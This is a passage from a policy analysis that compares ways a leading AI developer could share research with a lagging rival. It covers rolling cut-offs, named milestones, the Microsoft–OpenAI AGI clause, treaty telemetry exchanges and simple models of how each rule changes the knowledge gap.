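These licences can also cover work that matures after the cut-off. A licence between AT&T and IBM, which took effect in January 1995, covers patents on any invention "disclosed in any patent application filed" before 1 January 2000, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. The patent itself may be granted later. An AI agreement could similarly require the leader to deliver the eventual results of any experiment that appeared in its records before the date.

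Companies have gone to court over what a licence covers even when the patents have official filing dates. In the 1970s, Intel and National Semiconductor agreed to share patents with a first effective filing date before their agreement ended. A later owner of some of National's patents argued that the licence did not extend to reissued versions of them. More than thirty years after the original deal, the Federal Circuit held that it did, in *Intel Corp. v. Negotiated Data Solutions, Inc* (2012).

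The licensing textbook chapter *License Grant and Scope* notes that many patents may relate to the same basic invention, because applicants can divide, amend and extend their applications. A count of patents would therefore be a poor measure of how much one company had shared. A capture period avoids this problem because the licence covers all the related patents that meet its terms.

Unpublished research lacks the records that make capture periods work for patents. A patent office dates each application and keeps a public copy, so neither company can secretly change whether an invention falls within the period. The application must also describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The date on an internal AI experiment comes from the leader's own computers, the description may be a few words in a chat message, and the laggard may not know the experiment took place.

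A more basic difference is that cut-off delivery gives the laggard knowledge it can keep. Intel's engineers can usually read AMD's patents without a licence, and Intel needs the licence only to use the inventions without being sued. That permission can end if the agreement ends early, but a laggard that has learned a training method will still know it.

### The Bell System decree

The closest precedent for opening up everything produced up to a single past date is the 1956 antitrust settlement between the United States government and the Bell System, which dominated American telephony and owned Bell Labs. Bell had to license all its existing patents without royalties, including patents that had nothing to do with telephones.

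Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared later inventions that built on Bell patents with those that built on similar patents from other owners. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier version, Watzinger and colleagues (2017) estimated that follow-on innovation rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies.

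This is encouraging evidence that others can make good use of a leader's old research. It is less encouraging for a laggard, since the benefits appeared in industries that Bell did not dominate. This was probably because a new telephone equipment maker still had to sell in a market that Bell controlled. An AI laggard might also receive a useful method but lack the customers or computing power to benefit from it. The comparison is loose, though, because the decree removed a legal barrier to using inventions that Bell had already described publicly, and it did so for everyone rather than one rival.

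The decree's cut-off was also in the past. Bell had already done the research when it lost the right to charge for it, so the royalty-free licences could not discourage those inventions. A rolling cut-off could discourage new research, because it applies to work that the leader has yet to do.

### Publishing research immediately

The AI Futures Project has worked out the most detailed version of a rule with no delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which Axios covered on 9 July (*First look*, 2026), the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group recommends what it calls total research transparency. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said in an interview that companies should "basically publish everything about how they train AI models", while customers' conversations with AI stay private (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

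The plan separates inference data centres, which run approved models for customers, from research data centres, which contain everything needed to train a new model. The research data centres would be open to American and Chinese inspectors, but tech companies would still own and operate them.

Information inside the research data centres would go into one of two databases. A closed database would hold the weights, the models' internal activity, some datasets and some training settings, and no person could look at it directly. An internal open database would hold the rest, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. Researchers on the site could consult it freely. People outside could request material from it, or ask an AI to search it and write a report. Anything that left the site would also go into a public database.

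To make it harder to steal weights, the plan limits outgoing information to about one megabyte a second and auctions that capacity. A megabyte of plain text is roughly a long novel, so the limit leaves ample room for papers and code. Sending out a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take the whole connection almost twelve days. The limit would slow a theft but not prevent it, and the group describes it as one layer of defence.

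Members of the public could also buy computing time at the research sites and run their own experiments on unfinished frontier models. This would give outsiders much more than documents, because they could test a paper's reported results instead of taking them on trust.

The proposal keeps weights closed because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new one from published code. Most of the training data would also be in the closed database, where only AI systems could audit it fully, as one of the authors conceded in a discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. So although this is the most thorough proposal for openness, it leaves the same gap in access to training data as a more modest cut-off rule.

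### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project also considered two more secretive ways of continuing research. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a guarded site, and inspectors would release partly redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and inspectors would be barred from leaving the site or sending information out. The group estimated how much algorithmic progress would reach outsiders in each case.

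| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and documents | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | No information about methods | About 14% |

Another option is to ban AI research that uses a lot of computing power, which would leave few new methods to leak.

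The group calls these very rough guesses and says its members are not security experts. The figures also don't cover how quickly the leaks would happen. By these estimates, even if companies published almost everything they could, about a third of the progress would stay with them, presumably because it consists of things such as large datasets. Filtering the information would reduce the leak by only 20 percentage points, because researchers would still leave work each day knowing the main ideas.

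That is a problem for a rolling cut-off, which depends on the leader keeping its newest research secret until it is due. If nearly half of all progress leaks from a guarded site, an ordinary company is unlikely to keep a year of discoveries from a determined rival. The laggard would get some of the research early, and the leader would have a shorter lead than the agreement allowed.

The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. If only company employees and a few officials can see the research, governments will depend on advice from the people they regulate. Publication would let academics and competing companies check whether a training method was safe. It would also make it much harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model.

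Another of its reasons is that a company has little to gain from being first to discover a risky new method if its competitors will see the method at once. The group's example is AI that reasons in a form people can't read. Each company has a reason to research this today in case another does it first, but under full publication each could see that nobody else was trying. Delaying publication would weaken this effect, because the discoverer could profit from the method for a year or so before its rivals learned it.

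The group admits that leading companies and much of the American government would probably dislike the proposal. It also fears that if companies had to publish the results of safety tests, they would avoid tests that might embarrass them.

### Responses to the proposal

The reception was mixed, even among people who wanted more openness. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, did not agree with everything but loved the push for transparency. The METR researcher on Planned Obsolescence thought full publication would make it almost trivial to check whether companies were following a rule, but called it "a very tall order" because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the United States' lead over China. The project puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, happening at only 5–20%, and says the plan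 could work with less openness.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued that compulsory disclosure would weaken the incentive to develop new algorithms. The AI Futures Project replied that this was "a feature, not a bug", because an algorithm can't be undiscovered. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to slow everyone down. It works much less well for a technology-sharing bargain, in which the laggard gives up its own research in exchange for the leader's future discoveries and gets nothing if the leader stops making them.

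Krier may exaggerate the effect, since a company can still benefit from being first. A reader of the *AI 2040* announcement made this point against the plan, suggesting that it overstated how much publication would discourage research. A leading company would presumably keep doing research under a rolling cut-off too, as long as the delay was long enough for it to earn back the cost of its discoveries.

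Other readers worried that if openness turned out to be a mistake, governments could stop future disclosures but could not withdraw earlier ones. Someone might also use a newly published method to bring a model whose weights are already public to a dangerous level. A rolling cut-off would give the parties time to notice such a danger before delivering the method. But they would then need a rule that allowed the leader to withhold it, and the leader would be tempted to call its best research dangerous.

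*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, by the blogger 1a3orn, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider it safe, American regulators do not, and the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to ban it. 1a3orn objected that countries sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way. One of the plan's authors replied that they had left the structure loose on purpose, and that even a loose agreement would be better than the present situation. A technology-sharing bargain could hardly be this loose, because the side that is behind would need to know in advance what would happen if a delivery fell short.

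### Legal limits on sharing with a rival

Two competing companies would have to consider antitrust law before signing such an agreement. Hua and Belfield (2021) explain in *AI & Antitrust* that European Union law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and that section 1 of the Sherman Act is the American counterpart. The European rules can apply to any foreign company with customers in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Private claims can cost even more. Hua and Belfield cite a £14 billion claim against Mastercard that followed a European Commission decision imposing no fine.

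They think companies can structure many kinds of cooperation on AI safety to avoid serious antitrust trouble, partly because European law exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. The laggard's promise not to do research would probably be harder to defend than the leader's deliveries, because the promise removes a competitor, whereas sharing research can give customers better products from both companies. The companies would be much safer if a government required the arrangement or explicitly exempted it.

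Trade secret law protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Delivering research privately under a confidentiality agreement can preserve that protection, but publishing it ends the protection. The agreement would still be hard to enforce, because the laggard's researchers can't unlearn a method and a court would struggle to tell whether they had used it or reached the same idea independently. The leader may also need permission from suppliers, customers or research partners to hand over information it promised them it would keep private.

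If the parties are in different countries, export controls apply as well. Under American rules, sending controlled technology abroad can require a licence, and so can showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. A treaty between governments could change these rules, but an agreement between two companies could not. The rules have generally exempted information that is already public, so it might be legally easier for an American company to publish a training method than to deliver it privately to a Chinese rival.

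## Disclosing named milestones on a schedule

Under milestone disclosure, the leader must disclose only the achievements that both parties named when they signed, and everything else stays private. The parties would have to choose the milestones, write a test for each, appoint someone to judge the results, decide when disclosure is due, and specify what the leader must disclose.

### From a list to a disclosure

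A milestone can be a method, such as "a successor to the Transformer", or a result, such as "a model that passes a given test with half the compute". Results are usually the better choice because nobody knows in advance which methods will work, and a milestone defined by its result can cover a method that no negotiator had imagined.

Each result needs a test, such as a benchmark score, a position on a capability index or a measured saving in compute. Developers normally want to do well on tests, but here the leader would have a reason to do slightly badly, because passing would oblige it to disclose.

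This also makes it hard to choose a judge. If the leader judges alone, it can decide that it has not quite reached the milestone. If the laggard has to agree, it must see evidence, which may reveal part of the discovery. A neutral panel could examine the evidence in confidence, but it would need the power to open an inquiry itself, because the leader has little reason to ask for one.

The parties could make disclosure due on a calendar date or a set time after the achievement. Suppose they sign in January 2027 and choose 1 January 2028 for one milestone. A leader that reaches the milestone in February 2027 keeps its advantage for almost eleven months, but one that reaches it in December has only a few weeks. If the leader hasn't reached the milestone by the deadline, it has nothing to disclose, and the parties need a rule for that case. If disclosure were instead due twelve months after the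 achievement, the leader would keep its advantage for the same length of time on every milestone. But the parties would have to establish the day of the achievement, and a leader that reported it a month late would keep its advantage for an extra month.

The leader could disclose that it has reached the milestone, the evidence that it has, or the method it used. The method would help the laggard most, but knowing that the leader succeeded can help too, because it shows that a line of research works. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. DeepSeek may have been close already, but knowing that the approach worked presumably helped. If an agreement required the leader to announce a milestone at once and explain the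 method a year later, the laggard could get much of the benefit early, provided it was still allowed to do the research.

### A sample clause

A simple milestone clause might read as follows:

> If the Leader trains a language model that scores at least 80% on the Agreed Test, using no more than half the training compute of the Baseline Model, the Leader shall disclose the method to the Laggard within 180 days.

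This looks precise, but almost every phrase leaves room for a dispute.

| Phrase | What the parties could dispute |
| --- | --- |
| "the Leader" | Whether a subsidiary, contractor or university partner counts |
| "trains" | Whether a run counts if the leader stopped it early or never gave the model the test |
| "scores at least 80%" | How many attempts the model gets, and whether it may use tools |
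| "training compute" | Whether to include experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training |
| "the method" | Whether the leader owes every change since the baseline or only the most important one, and whether it owes the data |
| "within 180 days" | Whether to count from the end of training, the test or a judge's decision |

The phrase "training compute" would probably cause the most disputes. Suppose the leader trains a small model on the outputs of a much larger one. Training the small model may take a tenth of the baseline's compute, even though training both took far more than the baseline. The laggard would want to count only the small model, and the leader would want to count both.

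The leader could also stop just short of the threshold. Suppose it has two new methods that each cut compute by 40%. A model trained with only one of them uses 60% of the baseline's compute, so it does not meet the condition. If the gains are independent, a model trained with both uses 36%, which meets it. The leader could test the methods separately, learn nearly everything it needs to know, and put off the combined run. Or it could do the combined run but train the model slightly less, so that it scores 79%.

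The parties could make it harder for the leader to delay disclosure by stopping short of a threshold. They could set several smaller thresholds, so that stopping short of one delays only a small part of what the leader owes. They could require the leader to give the test to its best model every three months. They could also set a final date on which the leader must disclose whatever progress it has made, whether or not its model has passed the test. Adding that date would make the agreement partly one to deliver all research up to a cut-off.

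### What belongs on the list

The main attraction of a list is that the parties can share what matters to them and leave out the most dangerous research. They might include cheaper training methods and better ways of monitoring AI agents, but omit anything about designing pathogens or automating AI research. Under cut-off delivery, the leader has to justify each exclusion. With a list, it can keep any discovery that isn't listed without having to call it dangerous, and it does not have to open its archives.

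A short list of milestones could cover much of the progress, since two innovations accounted for most of the efficiency gains in language models in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues. But the parties would have to name such innovations in advance. A list of methods written in early 2017 would probably have included improvements to the LSTM and missed the Transformer, which Google researchers published that June. A list written in early 2024 might have concentrated on pretraining and missed the training methods behind o1 and o3.

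Defining milestones by results only partly solves this. A new method still falls outside the agreement if nobody thought to test for its main benefit. The parties could add a clause covering "any other discovery of comparable importance", but they would then have to measure importance, which the list was meant to avoid.

The milestones would also differ in value. If an agreement has ten and the leader must disclose three a year, the leader will presumably begin with the three that matter least. Assigning points to each milestone would help, but the parties would have to agree on the points before anyone knew what the discoveries were worth. They could revise the points later, but by then the leader would know much more than the laggard.

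Drawing up the list could give away research. If the leader proposes a milestone for models that keep learning after release, or insists on removing one, the laggard may infer that the leader expects to build such a model soon. A neutral drafter could collect proposals from both sides in confidence, or the laggard could write the first draft. The leader could also add milestones it doesn't intend to pursue, but these would make the agreement look more generous than it is.

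### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

The best-known contract to tie research rights to an AI milestone was between Microsoft and OpenAI. The milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reaching it would have reduced what OpenAI had to share, so the clause had the opposite effect to milestone disclosure and was closer to the exception for transformative AI in Stafford and Trager's model.

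Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received access to its technology. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI insisted that exclusive rights would revert to it once it achieved AGI. Microsoft probably found this easy to concede when AGI seemed remote, but the definition of AGI was poorly suited to a contract. It requires an AI to outperform "most people", and Reuters points out that it is unclear who those people are, how anyone could measure this before companies put the AI to work, and what many jobs are worth.

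OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a financial test for AGI, according to a December 2024 report in The Information (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profit is far easier to measure than intelligence. But the reported test concerned the ability to generate profit, so OpenAI might have argued that a new system qualified before it had earned anything. Profit also depends on prices, costs and competition, and a company could make a major discovery while losing money. The Decoder noted that OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

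Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely, based on a single high-performing model. OpenAI had a strong financial reason to do so, because declaring AGI would essentially have ended its payments to Microsoft, which Reuters puts at about 20% of revenue. A declaration could thus have saved OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue.

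On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. The announcement set out which rights depended on the panel's verdict, but did not name its members or state what definition they would apply. Six months later the companies changed the terms again.

| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
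| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap on the total |
| Cloud services | Exclusive rights for Microsoft to offer OpenAI's models to developers until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud provider, but its products normally appear first on Microsoft's |

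The October terms combined a milestone with a final date, so a dispute about AGI could not have extended Microsoft's access to research methods beyond 2030. They also defined research in unusual detail. The definition covered the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop its models and systems, as well as models meant only for research or internal use. For other models, it excluded the architecture, weights and code for running and fine-tuning them, and Microsoft kept its rights to those.

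Under this definition, whether a model counted as research depended partly on OpenAI's plans, which OpenAI could change. If OpenAI kept a powerful model for internal use, the model would count as research, and Microsoft's rights to it could end with the panel's verdict. If OpenAI meant to sell the same model, Microsoft's licence would run through 2032.

Microsoft had accepted some restraint as well. According to the announcement, Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which implies that it could not do so freely before. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before a declaration, its models would still be subject to compute limits. OpenAI described these limits as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably restricted Microsoft very little at first. Still, sharing research while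 limiting compute is close to a technology-sharing bargain.

The panel's role would need to change in an agreement that required disclosure. The panel was to act after OpenAI declared AGI, which made sense because OpenAI stood to benefit from declaring it. A leader that had to disclose a discovery after reaching a milestone would prefer not to declare the milestone, so a panel that waited for a declaration might never meet.

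The two companies' leaders continued to describe AGI differently. On Microsoft's earnings call the next day (Microsoft, 2025), its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he did not expect AGI "as defined, at least, by us in our contract" any time soon. He also called AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that a model may excel at one task without improving evenly at others, which makes any single threshold hard to apply. Late in the year, according to Reuters, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had not really noticed. His remark suggests how a dispute might have begun, though it was not a declaration under the contract.

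In a joint statement published by Microsoft in February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, as did The Verge. OpenAI had apparently never asked the panel for a verdict.

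OpenAI said the amendment would simplify the partnership and give both companies more certainty and flexibility. It also resolved a commercial dispute by letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. Directions on Microsoft (2026) recounts that in February Amazon became the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might contest the arrangement but did not sue. Under the amendment, Microsoft also stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI.

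The difficulty of defining AGI was probably not the only reason the clause ended, and perhaps not the main one, but both companies preferred dates when they renegotiated. On Microsoft's April earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood called the predictability of revenue payments through 2030 "a real positive", while Nadella emphasised royalty-free access to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. It is unclear from these statements whether Microsoft still has access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

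The case is discouraging for milestone disclosure. Microsoft and OpenAI were partners with a large common interest, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, and they had only one milestone to define. Two rival states would have less reason to trust each other and would have to define many more milestones. But the states could choose much narrower milestones, and a saving in compute is easier to test than general intelligence.

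### Milestones in drug development

Other industries have had more success with triggers that outsiders can observe. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a 2008 hurricane, and the market moved towards measurements such as the wind speed at a particular place. Wind speed is easy to check but only loosely related to an insurer's losses. An AI agreement would face the same choice between a milestone that is easy to verify and one that closely tracks the value of a discovery.

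The drug industry has used research milestones the longest. When a small biotechnology company licenses an experimental drug to a large manufacturer, it usually receives some money at once and more as the drug advances. Typical milestones are the first patient treated in each phase of clinical trials, an application for approval, the approval, and certain levels of sales. The companies negotiate a separate payment for each milestone, and the later payments are generally much larger. Separate payments account for differences in the milestones' value more sensibly than counting every milestone as one unit.

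These events are unusually easy to define because regulators divide the work into stages. A trial has a written plan, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its approvals. AI research has no comparable stages and no agency that decides when a training method has succeeded.

It is hard to know how often companies dispute drug milestones, because many of the contracts are confidential and many disputes go to private arbitration. Public cases show that even a clear event can lead to a lawsuit. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders a further $9 a share, about $6.4 billion in total, if the FDA approved three drugs by specified dates. Two approvals came in time. The third was due by 31 December 2020 and came on 5 February 2021, so Bristol Myers Squibb owed nothing. Nobody could dispute the date, but investors sued, alleging that the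 company had deliberately let the approval miss the deadline.

Bristol Myers Squibb was in much the same position as a leader under milestone disclosure, because it controlled the work and would have to pay if the work succeeded. Such buyers often promise to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones. An AI leader could promise the same, which would give the laggard some protection against a leader that deliberately stopped just before a milestone. But the promise would also commit the leader to pursue powerful capabilities at a certain pace, which is an odd requirement for an agreement meant to calm a race.

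Companies also disagree about whether the work itself is complete. In 2024 a Delaware court ruled that Alexion, a drug company, owed the former shareholders of Syntimmune $130 million for completing an early clinical trial. The written contract defined that milestone, but the parties still needed a judge to decide whether Alexion had reached it.

### Missile telemetry under New START

Rival states have also exchanged technical information on a schedule. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share telemetry from nearly all tests of long-range ballistic missiles. Telemetry consists of the measurements a missile sends back during a test flight, such as its acceleration and engine performance. The two countries needed the data partly to check limits on how much weight the missiles could carry.

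New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, had no such limit on weight. It kept a smaller exchange of telemetry to build confidence. The two sides shared data on an equal number of launches each year, up to five, and each country chose which of its own launches to share.

This rule avoided any argument about the value of the data, because the parties only had to count launches. But during the negotiations, Russia was developing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones, so Russia had reason to think that it would reveal more than it learned even if both sides shared data on the same number of launches. The annual cap and Russia's right to choose less revealing launches limited this imbalance. An AI agreement could similarly require the leader to disclose, for instance, three milestones of its choice each year, but the leader would then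 withhold the most valuable ones.

A missile launch is also much easier to count than a discovery. Satellites can detect launches, and the parties to New START notified each other of them in advance, but nobody outside a company can see when an experiment succeeds. Telemetry is also closer to evidence than to method, since it shows how a missile performs without explaining how to build it. A laggard that received only evidence of this kind would learn how far behind it was but get little help catching up.

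The exchange ended for political reasons, and neither government had to show that the other had miscounted its launches before it stopped sharing. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The treaty expired in February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021.

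### Whether a racer would disclose anyway

Academic scientists often publish intermediate results that could help their competitors. In one survey of nearly 2,000 geneticists, 91% agreed that researchers should share all their relevant data. If AI developers had similar incentives, a milestone agreement would mostly commit them to what they would do anyway. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* applies Remco Heesen's and Michael Strevens's theories of scientific sharing to AI developers.

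Heesen models a project with several stages. A scientist who completes a stage can publish it and receive credit, or keep it secret and get a head start on the next. The time each stage takes is random. Let c be the credit for a stage and t the time it takes on average. Heesen assumes that for every earlier stage j and later stage k,

c_j / t_j ≥ c_k / t_k.

If earlier stages earn at least as much credit relative to their difficulty as later ones, scientists who want only credit will share every result as soon as they have it, without any enforcement.

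A small example shows why the assumption matters. Suppose two equally fast laboratories must complete two equally hard stages, and one has just finished the first, which is worth 1. If it publishes, it collects 1 and has an even chance of winning the final prize. If it keeps the result secret, it has an even chance of finishing the final stage before its rival finishes the first, and so collecting both prizes. Otherwise the rival publishes the first stage and collects the 1, and each laboratory then has an even chance of winning the final prize.

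| Value of the final stage | Expected gain from publishing | Expected gain from secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 |

Under Heesen's condition, publishing is better only if the final stage is worth less than twice the first. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* argues that AI probably does not meet this condition, because so much of the value goes to whoever completes the last stage, even if that stage is no harder than the others. This could be true whether AI advances in one sudden leap or gradually. Developers would therefore not share by default, so an agreement would have to give them a reason to.

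With a final prize of 10, the reward for disclosing the first stage would have to rise from 1 to 5 for publishing to be as good as secrecy. In a technology-sharing bargain, the leader's reward is that the laggard stays out of the race. If the laggard does so after each disclosure, the leader in this example can expect 11, compared with 8 from secrecy and a race. But the threat of a race works only if the laggard can find out when the leader has reached a milestone without disclosing it.

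Strevens instead asks whether scientists would sign a contract to share information. Each research group has some probability of eventually making a given discovery. If two groups would both make it, each has some probability of making it first. Strevens argues that sharing information can raise the groups' chances of success without changing who is likely to be first.

Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of eventually succeeding and the laggard has a 40% chance, independently of each other. If both would succeed, the leader comes first 70% of the time. The leader then has about a 53% chance of winning, and the laggard has about a 23% chance. If sharing raises their chances of eventual success to 75% and 50%, and the leader's chance of being first stays at 70%, their chances of winning rise to about 64% and 24%. Both gain because sharing makes it less likely that neither makes the discovery.

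For AI developers, the assumption that sharing leaves the order unchanged is doubtful. *Openness Norms in AGI Development* points out that the argument fails if one side speeds up more than the other, which seems likely when the leader does most of the disclosing. Strevens might answer that a group doesn't know in advance whether it will be the stronger one, but people who run successful laboratories tend to think they are more likely than average to win. And if both parties are almost certain to reach the final milestone eventually, sharing can hardly raise their chances of success, so they will care mainly about who gets there first.

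Strevens also gives a practical argument for a broader rule than milestone disclosure. Other contracts would also benefit scientists, but Strevens thinks that those more complicated than sharing everything would be too burdensome to run. A contract to exchange equal amounts of information, for example, would require everyone to agree on a unit of information. This is a good argument for cut-off delivery if all the research is safe to share, but it is much weaker if the parties have to keep some research out of the agreement, because either rule would then require them to define what is excluded.

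*Openness Norms in AGI Development* proposes that developers agree to share only research relevant to safety. Each would have less reason to refuse because they would not expect this to change who wins the race, although some safety methods also make models more capable. The parties could limit their list of milestones to safety research in the same way, but such a list would provide little of the economic and military benefit that persuades the laggard to stay out of the race in Stafford and Trager's model.

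## How each rule changes the gap between the parties

The parties' willingness to keep the bargain depends on the knowledge gap between them. In Stafford and Trager's worked example, the parties cooperate only at a gap of 2, because the laggard would rather race if the gap were smaller and the leader would rather race if it were larger. Cut-off delivery and milestone disclosure specify what the leader must hand over, but they don't directly set the gap. Applying both rules to the same series of discoveries shows how each one changes it.

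The illustrative calculations below use the figures from the paper's example but do not come from the paper. The leader makes a discovery in 40% of periods and starts two units ahead. The laggard does no research and can immediately use whatever it receives. If a period lasts about ten weeks, five periods make roughly a year.

### One run of discoveries

The comparison covers three rules:

- **Matched sharing:** the leader hands over one older unit each time it makes a discovery, as in the basic model.
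- **Rolling cut-off:** at the end of each period, the leader hands over whatever it discovered five periods earlier.
- **Fixed schedule:** the leader hands over one unit every K periods. This is a simplified form of milestone disclosure in which every milestone is worth the same.

Suppose the leader made two discoveries in the five periods before the agreement, one in the second and one in the fifth. It then makes five more in the next twelve periods, which is close to the average. The table shows the gap at the end of each period, after any delivery.

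| Period | Discovery? | Matched sharing | Rolling cut-off | One unit every 2 periods | One unit every 3 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | No | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | No | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | Yes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | No | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
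| 11 | No | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Matched sharing keeps the gap at 2 by construction. It works only if the laggard sees every discovery as it happens, and small errors add up because nothing later corrects them. A leader that hid one discovery in ten would on average be a further unit ahead after 25 periods, which is also the leader's average time to reach TAI in this example. If the laggard instead obtains one unit through espionage and the leader goes on delivering one unit per discovery, the gap becomes permanently one unit smaller.

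### The gap under a rolling cut-off

Under a rolling cut-off of five periods, the gap is simply the number of discoveries the leader has made in the last five periods. The chance that it equals g is

P(g) = C(5, g) × 0.4^g × 0.6^(5 − g),

where C(5, g) is the number of ways to choose g periods out of five.

| Gap | Share of the time |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 8% |
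| 5 | 1% |

The gap averages 2, as intended, but it is exactly 2 only 35% of the time. It is 0 or 1 in 34% of periods and 3 or more in 32%. It changes in nearly half of all periods, and the chance that it stays at 2 throughout the first five periods is about 3%. A different delay wouldn't help, since the 35% stays the same with a delay of four periods and falls to 29% with three and 31% with six.

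However, the gap can never exceed five, and a lucky or unlucky spell stops affecting it after five periods. Leaks also have only a temporary effect. If the laggard steals a discovery, the leader would have delivered it within five periods anyway, so the gap soon returns to what it would have been. A rolling cut-off therefore limits the effect of espionage better than matched sharing does, which seems a real advantage given how much research leaks.

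Stafford and Trager worked out who cooperates at each gap by assuming that the gap stays constant while the bargain lasts. A party that expects the gap to change will calculate differently, so their thresholds don't apply exactly here. The table therefore doesn't show that the bargain fails two-thirds of the time.

The difference could make the bargain either weaker or stronger. Under a rolling cut-off, the gap is also the number of units the leader must deliver over the next five periods. A leader with a gap of 4 must deliver four units, twice the usual number, and could keep its unusually large lead by leaving the agreement. A laggard with a gap of 1 can expect only one unit over the same five periods. Each may therefore be more tempted to leave than it would be at a constant gap of the same size.

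But the laggard learns of each discovery five periods late, so it does not know the current gap. It cannot tell when the leader has been unlucky and start racing then. It knows only that the gap averages 2, and it might accept the bargain on that basis. The leader knows the gap exactly, so it can still identify a good moment to defect.

The laggard's ignorance also has a drawback. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay gives the leader more time to extend its lead before the laggard finds out.

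### A fixed schedule and its forecast

With a fixed schedule, the parties don't need to observe or date discoveries, but they have to predict how fast the leader will make them. If the leader makes 0.4 discoveries per period, one transfer every two and a half periods would keep pace, but the parties might easily choose one every two or three periods instead.

If the leader transfers a unit every two periods, it makes 0.8 discoveries on average between transfers and gives away one, so the gap shrinks by 0.2 per transfer. If the gap starts at 2, the leader can give away two units from its initial lead, and it defaults when it needs a third. On average it defaults at the fifteenth scheduled transfer, after 3 / 0.2 × 2 = 30 periods. This average is somewhat misleading because a few long-lived agreements raise it. In 49% of cases, the leader misses a transfer within the first ten.

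These figures don't account for the arrival of TAI, which would end some agreements before the leader ran out. If any given discovery has a 10% chance of being TAI, then in about 45% of cases the leader misses a transfer before anyone reaches TAI.

If the leader transfers a unit every three periods, it makes an average of 1.2 discoveries between transfers, so the gap grows by an average of 0.2 each time. After ten transfers the gap averages 4, twice its starting size. Bad luck early on can still eliminate the leader's lead, but the chance that this happens before TAI is only about 8%.

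| | One unit every 2 periods | One unit every 3 periods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discoveries between transfers | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Average change in the gap per transfer | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Pace at which the schedule would be right | 0.5 discoveries per period | 0.33 discoveries per period |
| Chance that the leader runs out before TAI | 45% | 8% |

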